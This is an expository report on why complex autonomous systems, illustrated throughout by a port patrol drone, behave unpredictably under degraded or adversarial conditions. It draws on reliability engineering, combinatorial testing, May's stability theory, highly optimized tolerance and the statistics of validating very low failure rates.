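# How system complexity produces unpredictable behaviour in hostile operating conditions

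## Complexity, predictability and hostile conditions defined

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, such as driverless taxis, warehouse robots, some air-defence weapons and software agents that write code or handle bookings. Most consist of many parts that depend on one another. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems want to know in advance what they will do. Predicting this is hardest when a sensor has failed, the radio link is poor, work arrives faster than the system can handle it, or somebody is trying to make the system go wrong. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have argued over how much of the difficulty comes from complexity itself.

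Part of the disagreement is over the words "complex", "predictable" and "hostile", each of which covers at least two different things. A drone that patrols the fence of a port can help to separate these meanings. Its satellite-navigation receiver works out the drone's position from the signals of GPS or similar satellites. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, from which the flight computer can estimate how far the drone has moved since its last satellite fix. A camera films the fence, and a radio link carries the pictures to an operator and commands back to the drone. The software's only rule for handling trouble is to fly the drone home if the radio link drops.

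### Many parts, and parts that interact

Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), roughly described a complex system as a large number of parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". The interactions matter more than the number of parts. An assembly line has many parts, but a breakdown in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant, by contrast, waste heat from one stage may be used to warm another, so trouble in the first can appear in the second, where nobody is looking for it. Both examples come from *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who gave the field the terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling".

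Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan or cannot easily see. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the resulting chains of events as "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible", and adds that components can interact unsafely even when they all work as specified. On the drone, the radio link and the satellite receiver have separate antennas and no wire between them. The fly-home rule still connects them in a way the wiring diagram doesn't show, because the drone suddenly needs the receiver to navigate home when it loses the link.

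Tight coupling is a different property, in which a link passes a disturbance on quickly and leaves little time or slack to intervene. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but simple in its interactions. When one part gives way, others soon follow, and everyone can see why. A university is loosely coupled but complex in its interactions. Its departments affect one another in unplanned ways, but a substitute can take over an absent teacher's class and a dean can delay a bad decision. The dam seems to contradict Dulac and colleagues' claim that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, so it is safer to keep the two terms separate.

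Designers can deliberately loosen a system. Dulac and colleagues point to air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. A simple equivalent for the drone would be to hover for thirty seconds after losing the link before turning home. The pause would not remove any interactions, but it would give the operator a chance to restore contact.

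### Knowing the rate and knowing the case

In general, predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do. They may be able to say how often it will fail on average without being able to say what it will do in a particular case. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes "reliability", which measures how often a system fails, from "predictability", which concerns what it will do in a given circumstance. One of its examples is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, but the person who lays it still cannot say who will step there, or when.

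Suppose two programs each complete 80 of 100 tasks on average. The first always fails the same 20 tasks, while the second fails each task at random one time in five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy does not distinguish such programs, and they propose a measure that does. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's repeated runs that succeed. For the first program, *p* is always 1 or 0, so the score is 1. For the second, *p* is 0.8 for every task, so the score is 0.6², or 0.36.

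The owner of the second program knows the failure rate but has no idea whether the next task will succeed. The owner of the first can hand the 20 bad tasks to a person, but only after finding out which they are. A high score shows that behaviour repeats, which is necessary for predicting it but not enough. The drone is the opposite case. Anyone who reads its software can say what it will attempt when the link drops, but nobody knows how often the link will drop over a port where nobody has flown before.

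Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to describe whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success. This report uses the word in its wider sense.

Neither sort of knowledge is ever complete. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the United Nations talks on such weapons, Wallach (2016) allowed only for degrees of predictability, and only "within the task limits for which the system is designed". Engineers call a similar set of limits the operating envelope, meaning the range of conditions for which they designed and tested the system. The drone's envelope might be winds below a certain speed, an open view of the sky and a working link. The ICRC notes that a robot that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes, even if nobody has modified the robot.

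### Faults, failures and fallbacks

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives computer science's standard definitions of fault and failure. In slightly simplified form, a fault is a defect inside the system, or a disturbance from outside, that can put the system into a wrong state, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that users see. Many faults never lead to a failure, and some lie dormant for years until particular circumstances activate them. If a technician mistypes the coordinates of the drone's home pad, the drone has a fault from that moment, but the failure comes months later, when the link drops for the first time and the drone lands in the harbour instead of on the pad.

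A failure in one component can also spread, because the component that relies on it receives bad input. That input is a fault for the second component and may make it fail in turn. Such a sequence is called a cascade. For example, the drone's receiver gives a false position, the autopilot steers by it, and the drone drifts behind a row of cranes that block the radio link. Losing the link triggers the fly-home rule, which steers by the same faulty receiver.

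In a common-cause failure, by contrast, one event disables several parts that people had assumed were independent. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in more than one component at once. Stopping the first failure in a cascade prevents all the later ones, but repairing one part after a common-cause failure does nothing for the others.

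A fallback is what a system is designed to do, such as stopping or asking a person, when it cannot work normally. Avižienis and colleagues describe a range of reduced modes, from slightly slower service down to emergency service and safe shutdown. Stopping is often a poor choice, even though it is the obvious one. The ICRC points out that a self-driving car travelling at speed on a busy highway can cause harm by stopping immediately, and that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

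A jammer switched on near the port would illustrate all of these terms. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals, and a powerful one that covers the right frequencies will block both the drone's link and its satellite navigation, which is a common-cause failure. Losing the link triggers the fallback, which needs a position that the receiver can no longer supply. Each part of the design was sensible by itself, but the fallback relies on equipment that the jammer disables along with the link.

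The inertial sensor can fill the gap only briefly. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate is 18 metres out after one minute and 1.8 kilometres out after ten. The camera might help, but this drone uses it only to film the fence. The drone's next action depends on details that nobody chose with this situation in mind. According to Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, AI systems that have no adequate rules for their conditions may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses, or behave erratically. The drone could do any of these. It might hover until the battery runs out, follow its drifting estimate out to sea, or switch back and forth as the signal comes and goes.

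### Bad luck and bad intent

Conditions are degraded when sensors, links, power or surroundings are worse than normal without anyone intending it. They are adversarial when an opponent chooses inputs or disturbances to make the system fail. "Hostile conditions" covers either or both.

Computer-security engineers distinguish random faults from deliberate attacks. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) uses "Murphy's computer" for a machine on which a program must work despite random errors and mistakes, and credits Anderson and Roger Needham with the phrase "programming Satan's computer" for the security engineer's problem. By contrast, the United States Department of Defense's definition of failure in autonomous weapons, quoted in the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly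 Autonomous Technologies* (2016), lists coding errors and degraded communications together with jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending counterfeit signals). A single list is reasonable for recording failures but a bad guide for estimating them, because an opponent looks for a drone's weak points, whereas a storm's effects are not aimed at them.

The physical event can be the same in both cases. A steep valley may block satellite signals and the radio link together, as a jammer does. A civilian drone may also stray into jamming that an army has aimed at missiles. For that drone the conditions are degraded, because nobody chose them to defeat it. In either case, the event does harm only if the system has what Avižienis and colleagues call a "vulnerability", an internal fault that allows an external one to do damage. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to radiation that gets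 in where shielding is missing. The drone's vulnerability is a fallback that depends on satellite navigation, and it exists whether or not anybody means harm.

### Three claims and a rival

The thesis that complexity produces unpredictable behaviour in hostile conditions breaks into three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The first is that more interactions leave more behaviour unexamined. Each of the drone's four pieces of equipment either works or does not, which makes 16 combinations. Testing the drone with everything working, and then with each item switched off in turn, covers five. The jammed drone, which has lost both its link and its navigation, is among the other eleven. Real systems have far more parts, and those parts can work partially, respond late or give wrong outputs as well as fail completely. ICRC argues that testers cannot try all the inputs and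 outputs of an autonomous robot, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tried.

The second claim is that degraded conditions make rare combinations of events more likely. Suppose the drone loses its link on one flight in 100 and its navigation on one flight in 100. If the two losses are independent, they coincide on one flight in 10,000. But if interference disables both at once on one flight in 200, the double loss is at least fifty times as common. Avižienis and colleagues write that most of the faults remaining in large and complex programs also depend on rare, intricate combinations, in this case of internal state and outside requests, which are hard to reproduce. Some appear only when the load on the system passes a certain level.

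According to the third claim, an opponent seeks those combinations out. Averages then lose much of their meaning, because the opponent chooses the flight. Someone who has watched the drone for a week may have worked out the fly-home rule. They can jam only the radio link, so that the drone turns for home, and then send counterfeit satellite signals that lead it to a field on the far side of the fence. The thief gets the drone even though every component, including the fallback, has worked as designed.

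A rival claim to all three is that added complexity can make behaviour steadier. If the drone has software that matches the camera's view of the ground to a stored map, it can find its way home without satellites. The software adds parts and interactions, but it makes the drone's behaviour under jamming easier to foresee. Engineers call this protective redundancy, and high reliability theory holds that duplication and overlap can make "a reliable system out of unreliable parts". UNIDIR presents both this view and the opposite one, that redundancy often causes accidents because it makes a system more complex and more opaque and encourages people to take risks. On the narrower question of sensors, ICRC takes the pessimistic view that combining several inputs leads to less predictability.

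Both sides can be right about the same machine, because they may mean different kinds of predictability. Wallach accepted that more autonomy and better software can make a system more accurate at certain tasks, but argued that they can also make its overall performance harder to predict. With map-matching, the drone may get home far more often, while its operators find it harder to predict what it will do when fog covers the ground or when the camera and the inertial sensor disagree about its position. Much depends on whether the new part fails for the same reasons as the old ones, because the value of redundancy, according to Avižienis and colleagues, depends on failures being independent. Jamming does not blind a camera, but fog does, and someone with a laser can.

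## What mathematics says about adding parts and connections

The port drone's equipment has 16 combinations of working and failed parts, and each further two-state condition doubles that number. Rain, darkness, a low battery, a crowded radio band and a dozen other complications bring the total to twenty conditions, which have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes a flight, testing them all would take about 20 years without a break. Thirty conditions have 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take about 20,000 years to test.

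Counting combinations alone overstates how unpredictable a system is. A word processor has far more than thirty settings, yet its users nearly always know what it will do. Most combinations are harmless because most conditions don't affect one another. Rain, for example, does not normally change what the drone does about a full memory card. It is more useful to count how many conditions must coincide before something goes wrong.

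### How many conditions trigger a fault

Suppose that two conditions together are enough to cause a failure. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone), for a total of 760. Testers need far fewer than 760 flights, because every flight sets all twenty conditions and so tests one setting of each pair. Eight well-chosen flights cover all 760 settings. If a failure takes three conditions, there are 1,140 triples with eight settings each, for a total of 9,120.

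Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on how many conditions must combine to trigger real software faults. If a microwave oven fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. Of 342 American recalls of software-controlled medical devices over 15 years, 109 had enough detail to judge. Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of those flaws, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In the bug databases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues then analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and found a similar pattern. Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of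 Standards and Technology (NIST), says in *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports needed six conditions or fewer.

Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ combinations. There are 48,450,000 possible settings of four inputs, and each test covers 4,845 of them, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests. In practice, about 20,000 might be enough, which is feasible if a computer generates them.

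Kuhn and colleagues also found that failures in products already on the market took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in software still under development. This counts against Avižienis and colleagues' view that most of the faults left in large programs depend on rare, intricate combinations of conditions, which Kuhn and colleagues had expected to see too.

This is only partly reassuring for an autonomous machine. Kuhn and colleagues say that their method suits software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take few distinct values. The drone meets neither condition, because it matters whether it loses its position before or after it loses its link, and wind speed varies continuously. Testers can sort winds into calm, moderate and strong, but they are then assuming that all strong winds have the same effect. One program in the survey planned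 operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

The counts also cover only failures that somebody noticed and recorded. A fault that needs nine conditions may not have appeared yet, so NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* does not guarantee finding every defect. Testers also cannot cover a condition they have not thought of. Kuhn and colleagues class the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. That velocity was outside the range for which the engineers had written the software.

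### May's limit on random systems

Counting treats the parts of a system as switches, but parts can also affect one another continuously, as species in a food web or generators in a power grid do. Until the 1970s, as Dunne recounts in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, ecologists generally believed that complexity makes such systems stable. They usually reasoned that a disturbance has more ways to disperse in a richer network. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed that complexity destabilises randomly wired networks. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) gives the result in modern form.

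May's model has *S* parts, all at rest in equilibrium. Each part damps itself, so when nudged on its own it settles back, at a rate May set to 1. A share *C* of the possible pairs are connected. Each connection has a random strength, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. A rise in one part pushes the other up if the connection is positive and down if it is negative. May asked whether a small nudge to the connected system dies away or grows as it travels from part to part.

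In a large system, the nudge almost surely dies away if σ√(*SC*) is below 1 and almost surely grows if it is above 1. The product *SC* is roughly the number of partners that act on each part. Their pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so the combined push grows only with the square root of the number of partners. Disturbances grow once this combined push exceeds the self-damping. The formal proof uses the eigenvalues of the table of interactions, which give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. For a large random table, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(*SC*), and the system becomes unstable when the edge of the disc passes zero.

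With σ = 0.25 and *C* = 0.2, the limit is 80 parts, because each part then has 16 partners and √16 × 0.25 = 1. Doubling the strength of the connections cuts the limit to 20 parts, while halving it raises the limit to 320, so a designer gains more by weakening links than by removing the same proportion of parts. May also found that grouping the connections helps. In computer experiments by Gardner and Ashby, essentially no 12-part systems with 15 per cent of their connections in place were stable when the connections were scattered at random. When the same density of connections is gathered into three separate blocks of four parts, 35 per cent of systems are stable.

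In this model, degraded conditions reduce the damping. If damage or overload lowers each part's self-damping from 1 to 0.7, the limit in the example falls from 80 parts to 39. A network of 60 parts that was comfortably stable becomes unstable, although nobody has added a part or a connection. In large systems the change is abrupt, so the network's performance in slightly worse conditions than usual may give operators little warning.

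An unstable system can still be predictable. Engineers can use May's criterion to determine whether a system will leave its equilibrium, but not where it will go. *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* tested mixed communities of bacteria in the laboratory. As the number of species or the strength of their interactions rose, the communities went from stable coexistence to partial extinction and then to endless fluctuation, in the order that theory predicts. MIT News compares the result to predicting whether water will freeze or boil from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its molecules. A later study, *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms*, started about 100 communities from various mixtures. With more species and stronger interactions, the same community could end in several different states under identical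 conditions. The number of species and the strength of their interactions are therefore enough to predict the kind of behaviour, but predicting the outcome in a particular flask also requires knowing the community's history.

### Systems that are not random

An obvious objection to May's model is that power grids, aircraft and forests are not connected at random. May's defenders largely accept this. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) presents the model as a counterexample to the belief that complexity always stabilises a system, which is a weaker claim than saying that complexity always destabilises it.

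The limit also depends on how the signs of the connections are paired. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) kept the strengths random but arranged them in opposed pairs, so that if one part pushes another up, the second pushes the first down, as with predators and prey or a heater and a thermostat. By their formula, this raises the limit from 80 parts to about 600. If both members of each pair push in the same direction, the limit falls to about 30. Parts that drive each other up are a common hazard in computing, where programs resend unanswered requests to a slow server and make it slower. The three kinds of network have much the same mix of positive and negative connections and differ only in how these are paired.

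Thorne shows why opposed pairs help keep a system stable. Suppose that one part pushes another up with strength 5 and the second pushes the first down with strength 4. Most of the two effects cancel out, and only half the difference, 0.5, can make a disturbance grow. If the combined effect of these imbalances across the network stays below the weakest self-damping of any part, the system is stable however many parts it has. Thorne's method works on a particular network with known connections, so engineers can apply it to a system they have built.

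Structure does not always increase stability, though. When Allesina and Tang imposed realistic food-web patterns on their predator–prey networks, stability fell, and a large share of weak interactions also made these networks less stable. But in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) found that stability in 116 real food webs was unrelated to the number of species, the share of connections or the spread of their strengths. When they shuffled the data to remove the surplus of weak interactions, stability declined with complexity, as May predicted. They suggest that this effect may be strong because their webs had only 6 to 54 species, while the theory concerns very large networks.

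These food webs also had to persist long enough for someone to measure them, as did most engineered systems in service. Their stability is evidence that their structure suits the disturbances they have already experienced, but only weak evidence that it suits new ones.

Connections that keep changing can also raise the limit. In *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026) let the strengths of the connections drift at random. When a disturbance starts to grow along one route, the route changes before the disturbance gets far. If the strengths change over about the same time as a part takes to settle, their formula raises the limit from 80 parts to about 186.

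### Highly optimized tolerance

May's networks have no purpose. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, instead models a system designed to do well despite a known hazard. The system is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A single spark falls on the grid. It does nothing if it hits an empty cell, but if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it by a chain of neighbours. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might fall.

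Suppose first that the forester plants at random. While trees are sparse, they stand in small clumps, fires stay small, and each extra tree adds to the yield. At a critical density, when trees fill about 59 per cent of a large grid, the clumps join into a single clump that stretches across the forest. One spark can then burn a large part of it, and further planting soon lowers the yield.

The forester could instead choose each cell, knowing where sparks are likely to fall. In one version of the model, a computer starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. This produces compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells that act as firebreaks, and the yield exceeds 0.9. Patches are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare, because a firebreak takes up room for trees and isn't worth having where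 it will seldom stop a fire.

For example, a forester has four firebreaks to place in a row of 100 trees, and a fire burns every tree in the patch where it starts. The spark lands among the first 20 trees 98 per cent of the time and among the other 80 trees 2 per cent of the time. The best plan divides the first 20 into four patches of five and leaves the other 80 as a single patch. The average loss is then 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 80, or 6.5 trees, whereas five equal patches would lose 20 trees every time.

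Then a new road brings campers to the far end, and sparks become equally likely everywhere. The equal patches still lose 20 trees, but the optimised row now loses an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 80, or 65. Even under the original pattern of sparks, a small flaw that lets fire jump the break beside the patch of 80 raises the average loss from 6.5 trees to about 26. The forester's records would have contained no sign of either problem.

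Carlson and Doyle found the same weaknesses on their grid. When sparks fell evenly on a forest designed for clustered sparks, large fires became more common than small ones, and one stray tree in a firebreak let the fire through. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness. It performs worse, but about equally badly wherever the sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle called the designed state "highly optimized tolerance", and Doyle later used the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems that resist the disturbances their designers planned for and are very sensitive to others.

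The number of parts plays no role in this. Both forests have the same 1,024 cells and the same rule for spreading fire, and differ only in how much they were designed. Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle varied the amount of design directly in *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*. With one adjustable choice, the best forest was a random one at the critical density. As they allowed more choices, finer patterns appeared, along with a series of trade-offs between different kinds of robustness.

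Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, objected that a sensible forester would not maximise the average yield. They solved a version of the model mathematically and found that where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 100 times larger. Enormous fires therefore happen occasionally even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks fall as expected. They then made the forester cautious by counting the loss of nearly everything as far worse than many small losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with more, and losses of the whole forest disappeared. They conjectured that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from a gap in the firebreaks or a change in the sparks, but did not test this.

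This objection weakens the strongest form of the theory. *Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes intricate structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour as inevitably intertwined. If giving up between half a per cent and two per cent of the yield removes the worst outcomes, much of the fragility comes from the designer's goal rather than from design itself. Carlson and Doyle had noted that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield to leave a margin for flaws.

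Critics and supporters also disagree about how well the model fits actual forests. Newman and colleagues calculated that it produces fewer large fires, relative to small ones, than appear in real records. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* later reported that historical fire records and a detailed simulation did agree with a model of this type. The dispute has little bearing on autonomous machines, since Carlson and Doyle never meant the grid to represent any particular system realistically. The model is useful because it shows that a system with a flawless record against expected hazards can still be severely vulnerable to others.

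### Complexity as a defence

The forester's firebreaks exist only because of fire. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue more generally that most of the complexity in technology and living things is there to create robustness. The basics of how a Boeing 777 flies are simple enough to study with a model in a wind tunnel, and the complexity is mostly in the controls that keep the aircraft steady in uncertain conditions. A building in a computer game needs no insulation or drains because it has no weather to keep out. Likewise, the drone would need only a fraction of its software to fly its round on a calm day with every signal present.

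On this view, hostile conditions also lead engineers to add complexity, so the thesis that complexity causes trouble in those conditions has part of the causation backwards. A simple comparison of failure rates can therefore be misleading. The more complex of two drones may fail more often only because its owners fly it in worse weather.

Alderson and Doyle define robustness in a way that can be checked. A speaker must name the system, the property that should hold, and the disturbances under which it should hold. For example, "the drone can estimate its position to within 20 metres after a minute without satellites" meets this definition, while "the drone is robust" names neither a property nor a disturbance. Without these details, any system could be called "robust yet fragile" after an accident.

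The fragility comes from the protective controls. Automatic controls steady a system while they work, but can do extreme damage if they fail or if somebody takes them over. Alderson and Doyle again use Ariane 5 as their example. When the software crashed its main flight computer, control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and was not needed at that stage of the flight. Engineers respond to such failures by adding more protection, which brings new weaknesses, and Alderson and Doyle describe the result as a spiral of complexity.

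They offer mainly examples for the spiral and acknowledge that no unified theory yet exists. There is a theorem for feedback controls, Bode's integral formula. A control loop shrinks disturbances at some frequencies and magnifies them at others. In the formula's simplest form, which covers many ordinary loops, the logarithms of these shrinking and magnifying factors add up to zero over all frequencies. If an autopilot halves the effect of gusts across a band one hertz wide, it must magnify disturbances elsewhere, for example by 19 per cent across a band four hertz wide. Better tuning can move this magnification or spread it out, but can't eliminate it.

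### When an opponent chooses the disturbance

Suppose that a fault in the drone needs four unusual conditions, each of which occurs independently on one flight in 100. All four coincide by chance on one flight in 100 million. An opponent who can bring about all four can cause the failure on the next flight, and one who controls two of them only has to wait for the other two, which coincide on one flight in 10,000. A low failure rate in ordinary service therefore gives no assurance against an opponent. The small numbers of conditions that Kuhn and colleagues found behind failures help attackers as well as testers, because there are fewer cases to search. Twenty two-state conditions have about a million combinations, but only 77,520 settings of four conditions. A set of tests that covers all of those settings protects against an opponent as well as it protects against chance, provided that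 the testers listed the right conditions and the order of events does not matter.

May's criterion covers only small disturbances to a typical network with random connections. Jacquet and colleagues note that even a stable system may amplify a disturbance before it fades, and an opponent who knows the connections can choose the disturbance that grows most. If a network passes Thorne's stricter test, every small disturbance begins to shrink at once, whoever caused it. This guarantee no longer holds if the opponent can cut or strengthen connections. The extra stability found by Ferraro and colleagues also depends on random changes, and they did not study deliberately timed ones. Bode's formula does apply to deliberate attacks, since the controls will amplify the shaking if an opponent finds the weak band and can shake the craft at that frequency.

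In the row of 100 trees, an arsonist would light the patch of 80. The optimised plan would lose 80 trees every time, while the five equal patches would lose 20. A forester who fears arson should therefore choose the equal patches and accept an average loss of 20 trees instead of 6.5 in years without arson. Carlson and Doyle's grid also yields equal patches if sparks are equally likely everywhere.

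Alderson and Doyle write more directly about attack than the other authors do. They argue that networks such as the internet cope well with broken components and brute force, but that small, targeted violations of their basic rules can be disastrous. They see the greatest danger in "parasites" that exploit the standard interfaces on which everything else depends. The drone thief's counterfeit signals are this kind of attack, because navigation satellites transmit in a published format that others can copy.

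## Why good test results may not carry over to hostile conditions

No tester can fly the port drone through a million combinations of conditions, but the owner can estimate its average failure rate by flying a random sample of missions and counting the failures, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters. This works well for modest reliability claims but becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. The result also applies only to missions like those in the sample.

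### The rule of three

If the drone fails on each mission with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier missions, the chance that it completes *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record over *n* missions would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three. After 300 flawless missions the bound is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent.

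The reliability requirement that regulators and engineers quote most often for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines.

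### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates required of software on which lives depend. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. One machine would take about 1.14 million years to fail once. Ten thousand machines tested together would take 114 years, and test budgets rarely cover more than ten.

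Software usually improves as engineers repair it, but Butler and Finelli found that extrapolating from this trend still led to impractically long tests. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

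Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written backup programs, because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs. They considered testing practical only for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't save time this way.

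### Starting from prior evidence

Most who have replied accept the arithmetic but deny that testers must start from ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms, in which an assessor begins with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in. An assessor who knows nothing beforehand and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds of another 1,000 without one. To reach a strong conclusion, the assessor therefore needs strong evidence from outside the test.

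Such evidence is hard to find. If a company's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the next one still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the machine and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. Cheap computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, but the simulator may not be faithful and the software that checks the test results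 may not be correct.

Conservative Bayesian inference gives a more exact answer. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show it is at least as safe.

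Suppose instead that engineers have good reason to be 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The worst assumption about the other 10 per cent is that the car is only just more dangerous than a human, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. A clean record over 69 million miles is about 2.1 times as likely from the good car as from the bad one, which is just enough to raise the odds to that level. If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, the car needs a clean record over 476 million miles.

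The whole reduction in testing comes from the initial 90 per cent, which somebody has to justify. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warned that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". The reply to Butler and Finelli is sound, but it therefore helps most where engineers already understand the machine and its surroundings well, which they seldom do in hostile conditions.

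### A failure rate belongs to a mix of conditions

The same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another because they use it differently. Zhao argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that any claim about reliability must therefore specify an operational profile, which lists the tasks and conditions a system will encounter and how often each will occur.

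Suppose the drone fails on one in a million calm missions and on 5 per cent of jammed missions. If a share *q* of its missions are jammed, its overall failure rate is (1 − *q*) × 0.000001 + *q* × 0.05.

| Share of missions jammed | Overall failure rate | Failures per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0051% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2,500 |
| 100% | 5% | 5,000 |

The drone is identical in every row. An owner who sees five failures in 100,000 missions may reasonably call it dependable, but the failure rate is 490 times higher if half the missions are jammed. The drone was already vulnerable to jamming, which caused 98 per cent of the failures in the second row, but jamming was rare.

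Flawless missions in calm conditions can't be used to estimate how often the system fails under jamming, however many the owner flies. Sixty missions under jamming have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. It is therefore better to test each condition separately and then combine the failure rates according to the expected mix of conditions. Zhao describes a version of this method in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then correct the results for the difference.

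The correction requires knowing the mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats the mix as uncertain when usage records are short, and includes that uncertainty in the final claim. Before the first serious jamming campaign, there may be no relevant records.

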